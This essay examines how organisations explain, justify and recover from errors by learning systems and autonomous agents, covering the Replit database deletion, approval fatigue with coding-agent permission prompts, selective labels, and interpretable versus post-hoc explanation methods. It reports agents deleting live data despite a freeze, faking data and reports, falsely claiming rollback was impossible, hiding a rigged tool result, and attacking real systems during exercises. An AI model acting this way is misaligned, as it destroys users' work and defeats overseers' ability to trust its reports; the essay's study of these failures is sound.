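# Explaining, justifying and recovering from the errors of machine learning systems that act with little oversight

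## Why errors go unseen in systems that learn and act alone

Machine learning systems learn their behaviour from data rather than following a programmer's rules. Banks use them to screen loan applications, hospitals to predict disease, and software firms to write and run code. Many keep changing after release, and a growing number act without waiting for human approval. People check only a small part of what such a system does, so an error can take effect and persist for weeks before anyone notices. Researchers and practitioners disagree about how an organisation should answer for such a system.

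### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent made by a company called Replit deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building with it. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of subscription-software companies. He typed requests in ordinary English, and the agent wrote and ran the code. The deletion happened about nine days into the project. SaaStr put the loss at 1,206 records of executives and nearly 1,200 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and, by SaaStr's count, had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

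The agent also produced false information. The Register's report, listed in the AI Incident Database as *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), quotes Lemkin's complaint that the agent had been hiding bugs with fake data and fake reports, and mentions a database of 4,000 fictional people. After the deletion, the agent wrote that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) was impossible, but the rollback worked.

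Accounts differ on the order of events. Huang (2026) writes in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that the agent invented the 4,000 people to cover up the deletion. The Register reports that the complaint about fake data came before the deletion, and does not say when the agent invented the people. The disagreement is hard to settle because much of the public evidence is Lemkin's posts and screenshots of the agent's own messages. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the story and, according to CPO Magazine, said a post-mortem was under way.

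Three demands arise from a case like this, and people often run them together: explain what happened, justify having allowed it, and repair it.

Fortune (2025) reports that, when questioned, the agent generated text explaining that it had panicked when database queries came back empty. This text is weak evidence because a language model asked for a reason will usually generate one, and nothing in the message shows whether it matches the process that led to the deletion. SaaStr found a more useful explanation outside the model. The development and live versions of the app shared one database, so commands meant for testing reached customer data. According to TechTarget, Masad added that the agent lacked access to the proper internal documents, which may explain its false claim about rollback.

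Even a complete explanation of the deletion would not settle whether Replit was justified in letting a development tool write to live data. Masad largely conceded that it was not when he called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. The user bears some of the burden too. The Stack pointed out that Replit's own quick-start guide described a rollback that covers database changes, and Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge what the agent told him.

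Recovering the data didn't require explaining or justifying the error. The data was restored before Replit had published a full account of the cause. Recovery did depend on a saved state, without which even a full explanation would not have brought the records back.

### Terms

A learning system here means software whose behaviour comes from data and may change after deployment through retraining, feedback or stored memory. An agent is a learning system that acts through tools, such as by editing files, sending messages or making payments. A model that scores loan applications is a learning system but not an agent, while Replit's product is both.

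Limited oversight means that people review only a small share of a system's decisions or actions, often after they take effect. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* that what matters is how much an agent completes before a person next gets involved. Whoever deploys the agent sets that interval, so the same model can fail differently on the same task at two companies.

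An undetected failure is an error or series of errors that has taken effect without anyone responsible knowing. Defensibility is an organisation's ability to justify a system's use and decisions, with evidence, to someone entitled to challenge them, such as a customer, regulator or court.

By these definitions, the Replit deletion was an undetected failure only briefly, since an empty database is hard to overlook. Wang and colleagues describe a less obvious failure. The agent of Lovable, another app-building service, wrote an access check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records. Of the 695 publicly reported incidents in their collection, 152 involved an error that no one noticed before it affected later actions or other people. They warn that such counts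 reflect what gets reported, not how often things go wrong. This is especially important for undetected failures, because a public collection can include only those that somebody eventually noticed.

### How errors escape notice

People often learn the right answer too late to stop a system from repeating its error. A lender that grants a three-year loan learns whether the decision was sound when the borrower finishes paying or stops, and by then the model has scored thousands more applicants in the same way. For some tasks, nobody ever learns the right answer. If a system summarises a long meeting and leaves out an objection, someone would have to replay the recording to check, and hardly anyone does.

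Even when outcomes arrive, they may arrive for only some cases. A refused applicant never gets the chance to repay, so the lender never learns whether the refusal was a mistake. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the known right answer for a case. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it for machine learning in 2017. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) recounts their work on bail, where a court can see whether a defendant reoffends while awaiting trial only if a judge has released that defendant.

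A made-up example shows how much can hide in the gap. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, approves 600, and sees 30 of those default. Call *q* the share of the 400 refused applicants who would have repaid. The lender's true error rate is then

P(default | approved) × P(approved) + *q* × P(refused) = 0.05 × 0.6 + *q* × 0.4 = 0.03 + 0.4*q*.

The lender's records contain no information about *q*, the share of refused applicants who would have repaid. They are consistent with an error rate anywhere from 3% of the lender's decisions, if none of those applicants would have repaid, to 43%, if all of them would have.

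A lender doesn't see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. One statistical correction is to give more weight to approved applicants who resemble the refused ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections of this kind often fail, even when the data contain everything the decision-maker knew. For example, if a lender refuses every applicant of a certain type, it has no approved applicants of that type to give more weight to.

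Courts can't observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, but the bail research found a partial way to estimate it. Judges differ in leniency, and courts assign cases to them more or less at random, so the defendants whom lenient judges release show how similar defendants detained by strict judges might have behaved. This comparison is no longer possible when a single model applies one cut-off to everybody.

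The problem predates machine learning and extends well beyond lending. Medical statisticians have long studied it as verification bias, which arises when only the patients whom doctors select for a definitive test get a confirmed diagnosis. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from hiring, child welfare, financial auditing and content moderation. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) makes the general point that the data available for judging a new system come from the decision process it is meant to improve.

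A trained model can also become less accurate through drift, which is a change in the data or in how the data relates to the right answer. For example, customers may move to a new payment app, so that a model for detecting card fraud receives transactions unlike the ones it learned from. Thieves may also change their methods, so that a pattern that used to be harmless now indicates theft. In both cases, the model keeps running and producing scores in the same format. Comparing new transactions with old ones can reveal the first change, but detecting the second requires knowing which transactions were fraudulent, and that information may be late or missing.

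An agent's behaviour can shift even when its environment stays the same. Wang and colleagues describe an agent running on Claude, a model made by Anthropic, that managed an office vending business for three weeks. Customers repeatedly persuaded it to make concessions. It set prices to zero, gave away stock and bought a live fish, until the business went broke. The shift appeared in the accumulated results but not in any single exchange, so someone spot-checking one sale might have seen only a generous discount.

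A feedback loop arises when a model's decisions affect the data it is later trained on. For example, a city might use a model to choose which restaurants to inspect. Inspectors visit the restaurants with high risk scores and record the violations they find. Low-scoring restaurants collect no violations because nobody inspects them. When the city retrains the model on these records, those restaurants seem even cleaner than before. The city can then mistake a gap in its data, like the lender's *q*, for evidence that the model was right.

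Finally, users may be unable to check an output independently. Replit promoted its service with the story of an operations manager who had no coding skills, and such a customer cannot check the code for errors. Experts can miss errors too. Wang and colleagues recount that Deloitte delivered a A$440,000 report to an Australian government department with invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm spotted them only after the report was published. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, in which 51% had difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the volume.

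### How closely people check agents' actions

All of this would matter less if a person carefully reviewed each action before it took effect. Coding agents are a good source of evidence on whether people do this, because many ask permission before they run a command or change a file.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. This rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most requests are routine, and if only one in a hundred were dangerous, a flawless reviewer would approve 99%. Two other figures are more informative. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they can be critical when a question seems worth reading, and 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing manual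 approval with an automatic filter, which is a reason for some caution, though the surveys by academic researchers suggest the same.

Wu and colleagues asked their 203 developers about seven types of action, from reading password files to changing live systems. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were almost as likely to do this as the rest (61% against 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance). Those who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to do it than those who knew of none (70% against 43%), and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each person used agents. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of the seven types. The sample came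 from social media and a paid survey panel, so the exact percentages should not be generalized to all developers.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 107 software practitioners. Of these, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Because these figures are self-reported, the true ones are probably worse.

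Errors go unseen partly because of how agents request approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the request. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Huang adds that even a careful person approves steps rather than outcomes, so a log might show forty-seven approvals without showing that together they produced an outcome nobody had approved.

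Someone who stops reading prompts may still be supervising by watching the agent work and stepping in. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect agents when necessary, and 52.3% said they check the result at the end. But The Decoder, reporting on an earlier Anthropic study, noted that experienced users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more often. Checking the result also misses some actions. If an agent reads a password file while writing good code, the code won't show it. Detecting that would require a record of the agent's actions, and only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they log or audit what their agents do.

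### Four views and five questions

There are four main views on how organisations should answer for systems like these. The first is that they should use interpretable models, whose whole calculation a person can read and follow, at least for serious decisions. The second is that they can use opaque models and rely on post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of an output produced by a separate method or by the model itself. The third, which is closer to engineering and accounting, is that they should rely on tests, stored records and outside audits, whether or not anybody understands how the model works inside. The fourth is that some failures will get past every check, so organisations should prepare to find them late and limit the damage.

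These views differ on five questions. Do explanations describe what the model did, or only sound right, as the message about panic may have? Do they help people catch errors? If the answer to either is no, post-hoc explanation is much less appealing. Can anyone find failures that nobody noticed when outcomes are recorded for only some cases? Can an organisation undo an error's effects, as Lemkin could with his database, even after other people have acted on the error? What must an organisation show when someone exercises a right to challenge it?

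## The case for using only models that people can read

The best-known case for abandoning opaque models comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should stop trying to explain black boxes and use interpretable models instead. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret.

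### Rudin's argument

Suppose a bank has an opaque loan model and a second, simpler model to explain it. If the simple model always matched the opaque one, the bank would not need the opaque one. If the two disagree for, say, one applicant in ten, the explanation is wrong for those applicants.

The bank can find the cases where the two outputs differ, but it is much harder to find cases where they agree for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a simple model that includes race can approximate the scores of a formula that doesn't.

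This argument works best against an explanation meant to copy the whole model. A narrower statement, such as "you would have qualified for the loan with $1,000 less debt", can be true without reproducing everything the model does. Rudin replies that several such statements may be true at once, and the lender doesn't know which change would be easiest for the applicant.

She also has more practical complaints. COMPAS ignores how serious the current charge is, and a judge who can't see the formula may not know to allow for that. It also takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks have a 1% chance of mistyping each one, the chance of at least one error in a defendant's file is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

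Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version of the rule would require sellers to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She does not object to black boxes where little is at stake, and *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) gives online advertising and handwriting recognition as examples.

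### Rule lists, scoring systems and additive models

A decision list is a series of if-then rules, and the first rule that fits a case decides it. Rudin's example predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. An algorithm called CORELS chose these rules from data by minimising

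share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ set at 0.01, an extra rule must cut the error by at least one percentage point to be included. On data from Broward County, Florida, the three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS.

The three rules performed as well as COMPAS, but that is weak evidence of how they would perform against a neural network. COMPAS is a formula that experts designed by hand, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it.

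A scoring system adds up a few whole-number points. Doctors have written them by hand for decades, but an algorithm can also choose the items and points. One that Rudin reproduces predicts arrest within three years of release. It gives one point for two or more prior arrests, another for a longer record of arrests, one for any prior arrest under a local ordinance, and one for being 18 to 24 at release. It subtracts a point for being 40 or older. The total converts to a risk:

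| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old whose only prior arrest was under a local ordinance gets one point for his age and one for the arrest, so his risk is 73.1%. A 41-year-old with the same record loses one point for his age and gets one for the arrest, so his score is 0 and his risk is 26.9%. If the younger man can show that the arrest record belongs to somebody else, he can work out for himself that his risk should be 50%.

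Generalised additive models replace the points with curves:

g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ)

Here *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so E[y] is the event's probability, *p*. Each xᵢ is a fact about the person, such as age, and fᵢ is a curve that turns that fact into an amount of risk. The starting value is b₀. For yes-or-no outcomes, *g* is usually the log odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The scoring system above is a special case in which b₀ is −1 and every curve is a step worth one point. A score of 2 gives log odds of 2 − 1 = 1, which is a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73.1%, as in the table.

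A generalized additive model adds up one curve for each fact, so a reader can plot each curve to see how much its fact adds to the prediction, whatever the other facts are. Some versions also include terms for pairs of facts, which a reader can view as heat maps.

### The asthma rule

The standard example of what people can learn by reading a model comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Two decades later, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues described what had gone wrong and tried the same task again with an additive model.

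Neural networks were the most accurate models in the original project, but another method produced rules that people could read. According to one of these rules, patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent home asthma patients who needed intensive care.

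An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught this, because the patients in the test data had received the same intensive care and so the rule made the predictions more accurate. As with the lender's refused applicants, the records didn't show what would have happened if the decision had been different.

The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, though nobody had confirmed this by inspecting them. They knew ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns about other groups, perhaps pregnant women, that nobody could see. So they decided to use only models that people could read, even if these were somewhat less accurate.

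Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on one of the project's datasets, of 14,199 patients. The model learned the asthma pattern again, but an expert could remove the pattern by deleting or redrawing one graph. The model also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably because they too got earlier or more aggressive care. The odd shape of the heart-rate graph led the researchers to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because someone had entered every normal reading as zero.

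The case supports Rudin, but it also shows that finding errors in a readable model depends heavily on the reader. The original team had readable models too, and had not recognised the problems with lung disease and chest pain. Whether a pattern counts as an error also depends on what the model is used for. In a later talk, Caruana (2022) noted that the unedited model works well for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under normal care, and needs repair only before it is used to guide treatment.

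### Why an accurate readable model might exist

Rudin thinks that readable models are often as accurate as other models, and her case would be much weaker if they usually weren't. With a finite dataset, many models of different forms may predict almost equally well. Researchers call this collection of models the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. Rudin presents this as a theory that would explain her experience, and she "suspects" that large Rashomon sets are common.

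The evidence comes mostly from tables of data whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or debt. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The most accurate predictors were simple models that her team refined by reading the results and correcting the data. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO asked contest entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's group entered an interpretable additive model instead, won a prize, and reported that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on the contest data.

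Caruana and colleagues report AUC, which is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who didn't. Their additive model with pair terms scored 0.858 on pneumonia, against 0.846 for random forests and 0.849 for boosted trees, two opaque methods. On a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, it scored almost the same as boosted trees (0.783 against 0.784).

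Most of these results come from people who are skilled at building readable models, and the pneumonia project itself provides a counterexample. On one of its datasets, a neural network scored 0.86, while logistic regression, the simple model that the team preferred, scored 0.77. A better readable model might have closed that gap, but Rudin accepts that building one can take considerable effort and expertise.

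A large Rashomon set also creates a problem, because models with the same accuracy can give contradictory explanations for the same case (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*). Two equally accurate rule lists, though readable, might treat the same defendant differently. Reading one of them would show why it predicted an arrest, but not why the court should prefer it to the other. Rudin regards the choice as an advantage because experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them, though the defendant may not see it as one.

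### Images, size and retraining

Images and text don't come in meaningful columns, and nobody could interpret a short formula over a million pixels. For these data, Rudin builds a different kind of readability into the network. Her group's prototype networks classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as a typical sparrow's head, and adding up the similarities. She reports that they are about as accurate as the networks they are based on. The comparisons determine the answer, but a neural network still computes each similarity, and nobody can follow that part of the calculation. Rudin treats interpretability as a spectrum, so she can count such a model as interpretable, but it doesn't meet the stricter standard of a model whose whole calculation a person can read.

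Readable models can also grow too large to read. Caruana and colleagues built a model with 4,456 terms to predict which patients will return to hospital. They suggest sorting the terms by how much they affect one patient, since fewer than 100 usually matter for any individual. Rudin similarly argues that a loan model might contain hundreds of separate reasons for refusal, but a refused applicant needs to see only one that applies to her.

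I think this works better for explaining a decision than for finding a fault.

A reviewer looking for another rule like the asthma one has to check the terms that lower risk as well as those that raise it, across all kinds of patients. If the model has thousands of terms, the reviewer can again check only a small sample.

Retraining is another problem, because the model in use may no longer be the one that someone inspected. Caruana and colleagues warn that if developers add or remove a feature and retrain, the graphs for other features can change too. Decision trees are so unstable that a small change in the data can produce a completely different tree. Rudin defends instability because it gives experts more models to choose from, which helps when an expert is choosing a model but doesn't help much if the system retrains unattended every night.

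Readable models are easier to inspect repeatedly. A reviewer can compare yesterday's three rules with today's in a minute, and software can flag any curve that has changed. But somebody still has to decide whether the change is acceptable, and rereading a fraud rule will not show that thieves have changed their methods.

### Language models built to be readable

Agents run on language models, which are far larger than the models in the examples so far. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys attempts to make language models readable from the start and groups them under five design principles, including sparsity and alignment with human concepts. Two recent projects show the abilities and drawbacks of these approaches.

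Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights, the learned numbers that connect the parts of a network, to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero, so each part had few connections to trace. The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest piece of the network, or circuit, that could do each one. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance.

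One task was to close a quotation with the right mark, single or double. The circuit for this had 12 nodes and nine connections. An early layer detected the opening mark and recorded its type, and a later layer copied the type from that position. Freezing everything outside the circuit at average values did not hurt performance on the task, but removing the circuit hurt it badly.

A circuit for counting brackets gave more useful evidence, because reading its mechanism let researchers predict an error before they saw it. The circuit averages a signal over all the preceding text, so they expected a very long list to dilute the signal and make the model choose the wrong closing bracket. The model did fail in this way, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

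However, the researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand. They chose circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues consider them "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people could explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, which was not true of ordinary models, but sparse models still need the extra computing power.

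Madsen and colleagues, at a company called Guide Labs, accept less readability in return for more capability. Their model, Steerling-8B, has about eight billion parameters. Just before the output, an extra layer rewrites the network's internal state as a sum, so that the score for each possible next word is

score = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder.

The labelled concepts come from a library of more than 33,000 topics and styles. The sum is exact, as in an additive model, so a user can see how much each concept contributed to a word and turn it up or down. However, an ordinary opaque network computes how active each concept is. A label can also be incomplete, as when a concept labelled "sports" might carry hidden information about gender.

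By the company's own measure, concepts account for about 88% of the output scores. That figure includes the unlabelled concepts, which outnumber the labelled ones three to one. The developers kept the remainder because removing it reduced the model's capability too much, and they say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

The reported disadvantage is much smaller than for sparse models. Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance is within roughly 10% of that of similar-sized models that used two to 16 times more computing power. In the company's experiments with smaller models, the penalty for adding concepts did not grow with scale. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey from earlier in 2026, says that such models typically underperform black boxes on large, complex tasks. Guide Labs' results would count against this view if outside researchers confirmed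 them, though Steerling-8B is readable only in its last step.

Rudin's proposed rule therefore does little to restrict an agent like Replit's. It forbids a black box only when an interpretable model can do the job equally well, and nobody has built an interpretable model that can write and run an app from requests in ordinary English. A company could still withhold particular decisions from the agent, for example by having it gather a customer's documents but using a published scoring system to decide on the loan.

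## The case for explaining opaque models after training

Companies already rely on opaque models for work that no readable model can yet do. Supporters of post-hoc explanation argue that somebody therefore has to build tools that show why those models act as they do.

### Amodei's argument

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues forcefully for this view in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He starts from the point that training a language model produces billions of numbers that perform tasks in ways people don't understand. When a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another, or why it made a mistake when it is usually accurate.

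Developers who don't know how a model works can neither predict nor rule out harmful behaviour they haven't yet seen. Amodei thinks testing is especially weak against deception, because a deceptive model could behave well whenever someone tests it. He compares such testing to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. Opacity also keeps models out of jobs where a few mistakes would do great harm, or where the law requires an explanation, as with mortgages.

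He hopes for the equivalent of a medical scan, which would reveal many kinds of faults in a model before it goes into use. In 2025 he expected a reliable version within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems by 2027. He worried that far more capable models would arrive first.

A critic could accept all of this and conclude that companies should hold opaque models back, but investigators would still need post-hoc tools for errors that opaque agents have already made. They have to study the model that acted, even if a readable one would have been a better choice. This case for post-hoc tools doesn't depend on Amodei's forecast that nobody can stop the technology, though people can steer it. His forecast is about companies and governments, and he heads one of those companies, Anthropic, which he says hopes to gain a commercial advantage in industries that value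 explanations.

Rudin objects that an explanation which always matched the model could replace it. Supporters of post-hoc methods mostly accept this. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, agree that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. For complex models, they and others try only to answer one question about one output. The methods differ in which question they answer, so a user who mistakes one question for another can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct result.

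### Which inputs mattered

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method that estimates which parts of an input raised or lowered a prediction. Users can apply it without seeing inside the model, as long as they can run the model many times.

One of their examples is a model that sorts posts from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. To explain its prediction for one post, LIME follows these steps:

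1. Treat each word in the post as something that can be present or absent.
2. Make thousands of altered copies of the post by deleting words at random.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the probability it gives for "atheism".
4. Give more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
5. Fit a simple formula that predicts those probabilities by adding up one number per word, using no more words than a person can take in.

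The last step chooses the formula *g* that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where *z* is an altered copy, f(z) is the model's output for it, and g(z) is the simple formula's output. The weight π(z) is 1 for an exact copy and shrinks towards 0 as the copies become less similar. The numbers in the finished formula are the explanation. A large positive number for a word means that, in posts like this one, the word makes the model more likely to choose "atheism".

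The model in the example classified 94% of unseen posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. As with the asthma rule, accuracy on similar data did not reveal the fault. Here, people found it even though the model was opaque, which weakens Caruana's reason for giving up on neural networks. They had to look at a post in which the fault showed, so Ribeiro and colleagues added a procedure for choosing a small, varied set of predictions to inspect.

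LIME's formula holds only near the case it explains. If the model's behaviour changes sharply even among close copies of that case, no simple sum will fit well, though the user can measure how bad the fit is. The choice of parts also limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". LIME explains images by greying out patches, so it cannot show that the label depends on the tint of the whole photograph.

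Shapley values serve a similar purpose but use a stricter rule for dividing the credit. They come from game theory, where they split a payoff among players who earned it together. In Lundberg and Lee's version, called SHAP, the players are the facts about a case and the payoff is the prediction.

Suppose a lending model estimates these risks that an application will end in refusal:

| Applicant | Refusal risk |
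|---|---|
| Ordinary income, ordinary debt | 0.20 |
| Low income, ordinary debt | 0.30 |
| Ordinary income, high debt | 0.50 |
| Low income, high debt | 0.80 |

An applicant with low income and high debt has a risk 0.60 above the baseline. How much of that comes from income depends on the order in which one adds the two facts. If income comes first, it raises the risk from 0.20 to 0.30, a rise of 0.10. If debt comes first, income then raises the risk from 0.50 to 0.80, a rise of 0.30. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

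income = (0.10 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.20

debt = (0.30 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.40

The baseline and the two shares add up to the prediction: 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.80. With *n* facts, the share of fact *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other facts, |S| is the number of facts in the set, and f(S) is the prediction from those facts alone. The fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the facts in *S* come before *i*. With two facts it is always one half, as in the example.

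Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only division that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the prediction, and a missing fact must get a share of zero. If the model changes so that a fact contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its share must not fall. LIME's usual weights don't guarantee all three conditions, but Lundberg and Lee found weights with which LIME produces Shapley values.

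The proof doesn't define what it means for a fact to be absent. Most models can't score an application with the income left blank, so SHAP averages the prediction over a range of possible incomes. Ideally, these come from people who match the applicant in the facts already included. A common shortcut is to draw them from everybody, which can create impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The number of combinations also doubles with each added fact and passes a million at 20 facts, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample.

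Shares can also hide how facts interact. In the lending example, low income and high debt together add 0.20 beyond what they add separately, and the method gives half of this to each. A bank that saw only the shares wouldn't know that the model treats the combination as especially risky.

The applicant also cannot use the shares to work out how much changing one factor would lower her risk. Debt has a share of 0.40, but bringing her debt down to an ordinary level would cut her risk from 0.80 to 0.30, a drop of 0.50.

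### What would have changed the decision

An applicant who wants to know what to change needs a counterfactual explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter and colleagues, 2017) defines one as a statement that the model gave a certain score because some facts had certain values, and would have given another score if those values alone had been different. If the bank refuses everyone with a risk above 0.40, the applicant in the example would have been accepted with ordinary debt. Ordinary income alone would have left her risk at 0.50, still above the limit.

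Real applications contain many facts that can take many values, so somebody has to search for the smallest change that works. Wachter and colleagues leave the trained model as it is and look for an altered applicant x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here *x* is the real applicant, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered one, and y′ is the score she wants. The first term is a penalty for missing that score, and the second is the distance between the real and altered applicants. The search starts with a modest value of λ, the weight on the penalty, and raises it until the altered applicant's score is close enough to the target.

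The result depends heavily on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is a measure of how much fact *k* usually varies between people. Suppose it is $10,000 for income and $2,000 for debt, and that the applicant could succeed with either $5,000 more income or $3,000 less debt. The distances are 5,000/10,000 = 0.5 and 3,000/2,000 = 1.5, so the search recommends the change in income. If it had compared plain dollars, it would have recommended the change in debt. Adding up absolute differences also tends to leave most facts untouched, which keeps the explanation short.

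A search for the smallest change that would alter a model's answer can produce different results depending on where it starts, and Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several of them. This partly meets Rudin's complaint that lenders don't know which change would be easiest, since applicants can choose for themselves. But the search could produce an impossible change, such as being ten years younger, unless someone rules out changes to age. With photographs, the smallest change is often so slight that people can barely see it, so an explanation made of such changes would be useless to them even though it was true.

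Counterfactuals are also much better at showing that a fact mattered than at showing that it didn't. If the search for a counterfactual changes an applicant's race, then race affected the decision about that person. If it changes only her income, race may still have mattered, because the search finds only some of the changes that would have led to a different outcome. Wachter and colleagues think statistics over many decisions are a better way to find systematic bias.

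### An agent that misreported its tool

An agent works from a record that grows with every action, rather than from a fixed set of boxes like those on a loan form, and its errors may depend on steps it never wrote down. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a small error of this kind, which Anthropic found while examining its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release.

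A user gave the model an arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different number, although it had instructions to report results accurately. This misled the user about the tool's result. An agent that did the same with a company's accounts could hide a discrepancy that someone needed to see.

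Methods that vary the input could identify part of the cause. An investigator might change the tool's result to 480 or 600 and run the model again. If it still reported 491, the tool's result had little influence on the answer. LIME or Shapley values could express the same finding as a low weight for the tool's output. These methods wouldn't show how the model reached 491, or whether anything inside it represented the conflict.

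The easiest place to look for an explanation of a language model's behavior is its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so its answer can build on the intermediate steps it has written. The model takes in the task and the results so far and produces readable reasoning along with its answer, so nobody has to train a separate explainer. Because agents alternate between reasoning and action, an investigator can compare each action with the text that came just before it.

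If the model had written that the tool looked unreliable and that it would use its own calculation, the reader would have a likely cause. Its answer gave no such explanation, so the model may have overlooked the tool's result, preferred its own calculation, or set out to deceive.

Investigators can also combine chain of thought with counterfactuals. In September 2026, Anthropic published a study of incidents in which its models attacked real organisations' systems during security exercises. The exercises should have had no internet connection, but somebody had configured them wrongly. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic had largely accepted this as the reason for the attack, but it later withdrew that judgement. For the new study, researchers used a method they call resampling, in which they restarted the models from chosen points in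 the record, edited the evidence the models saw, and checked whether they acted differently.

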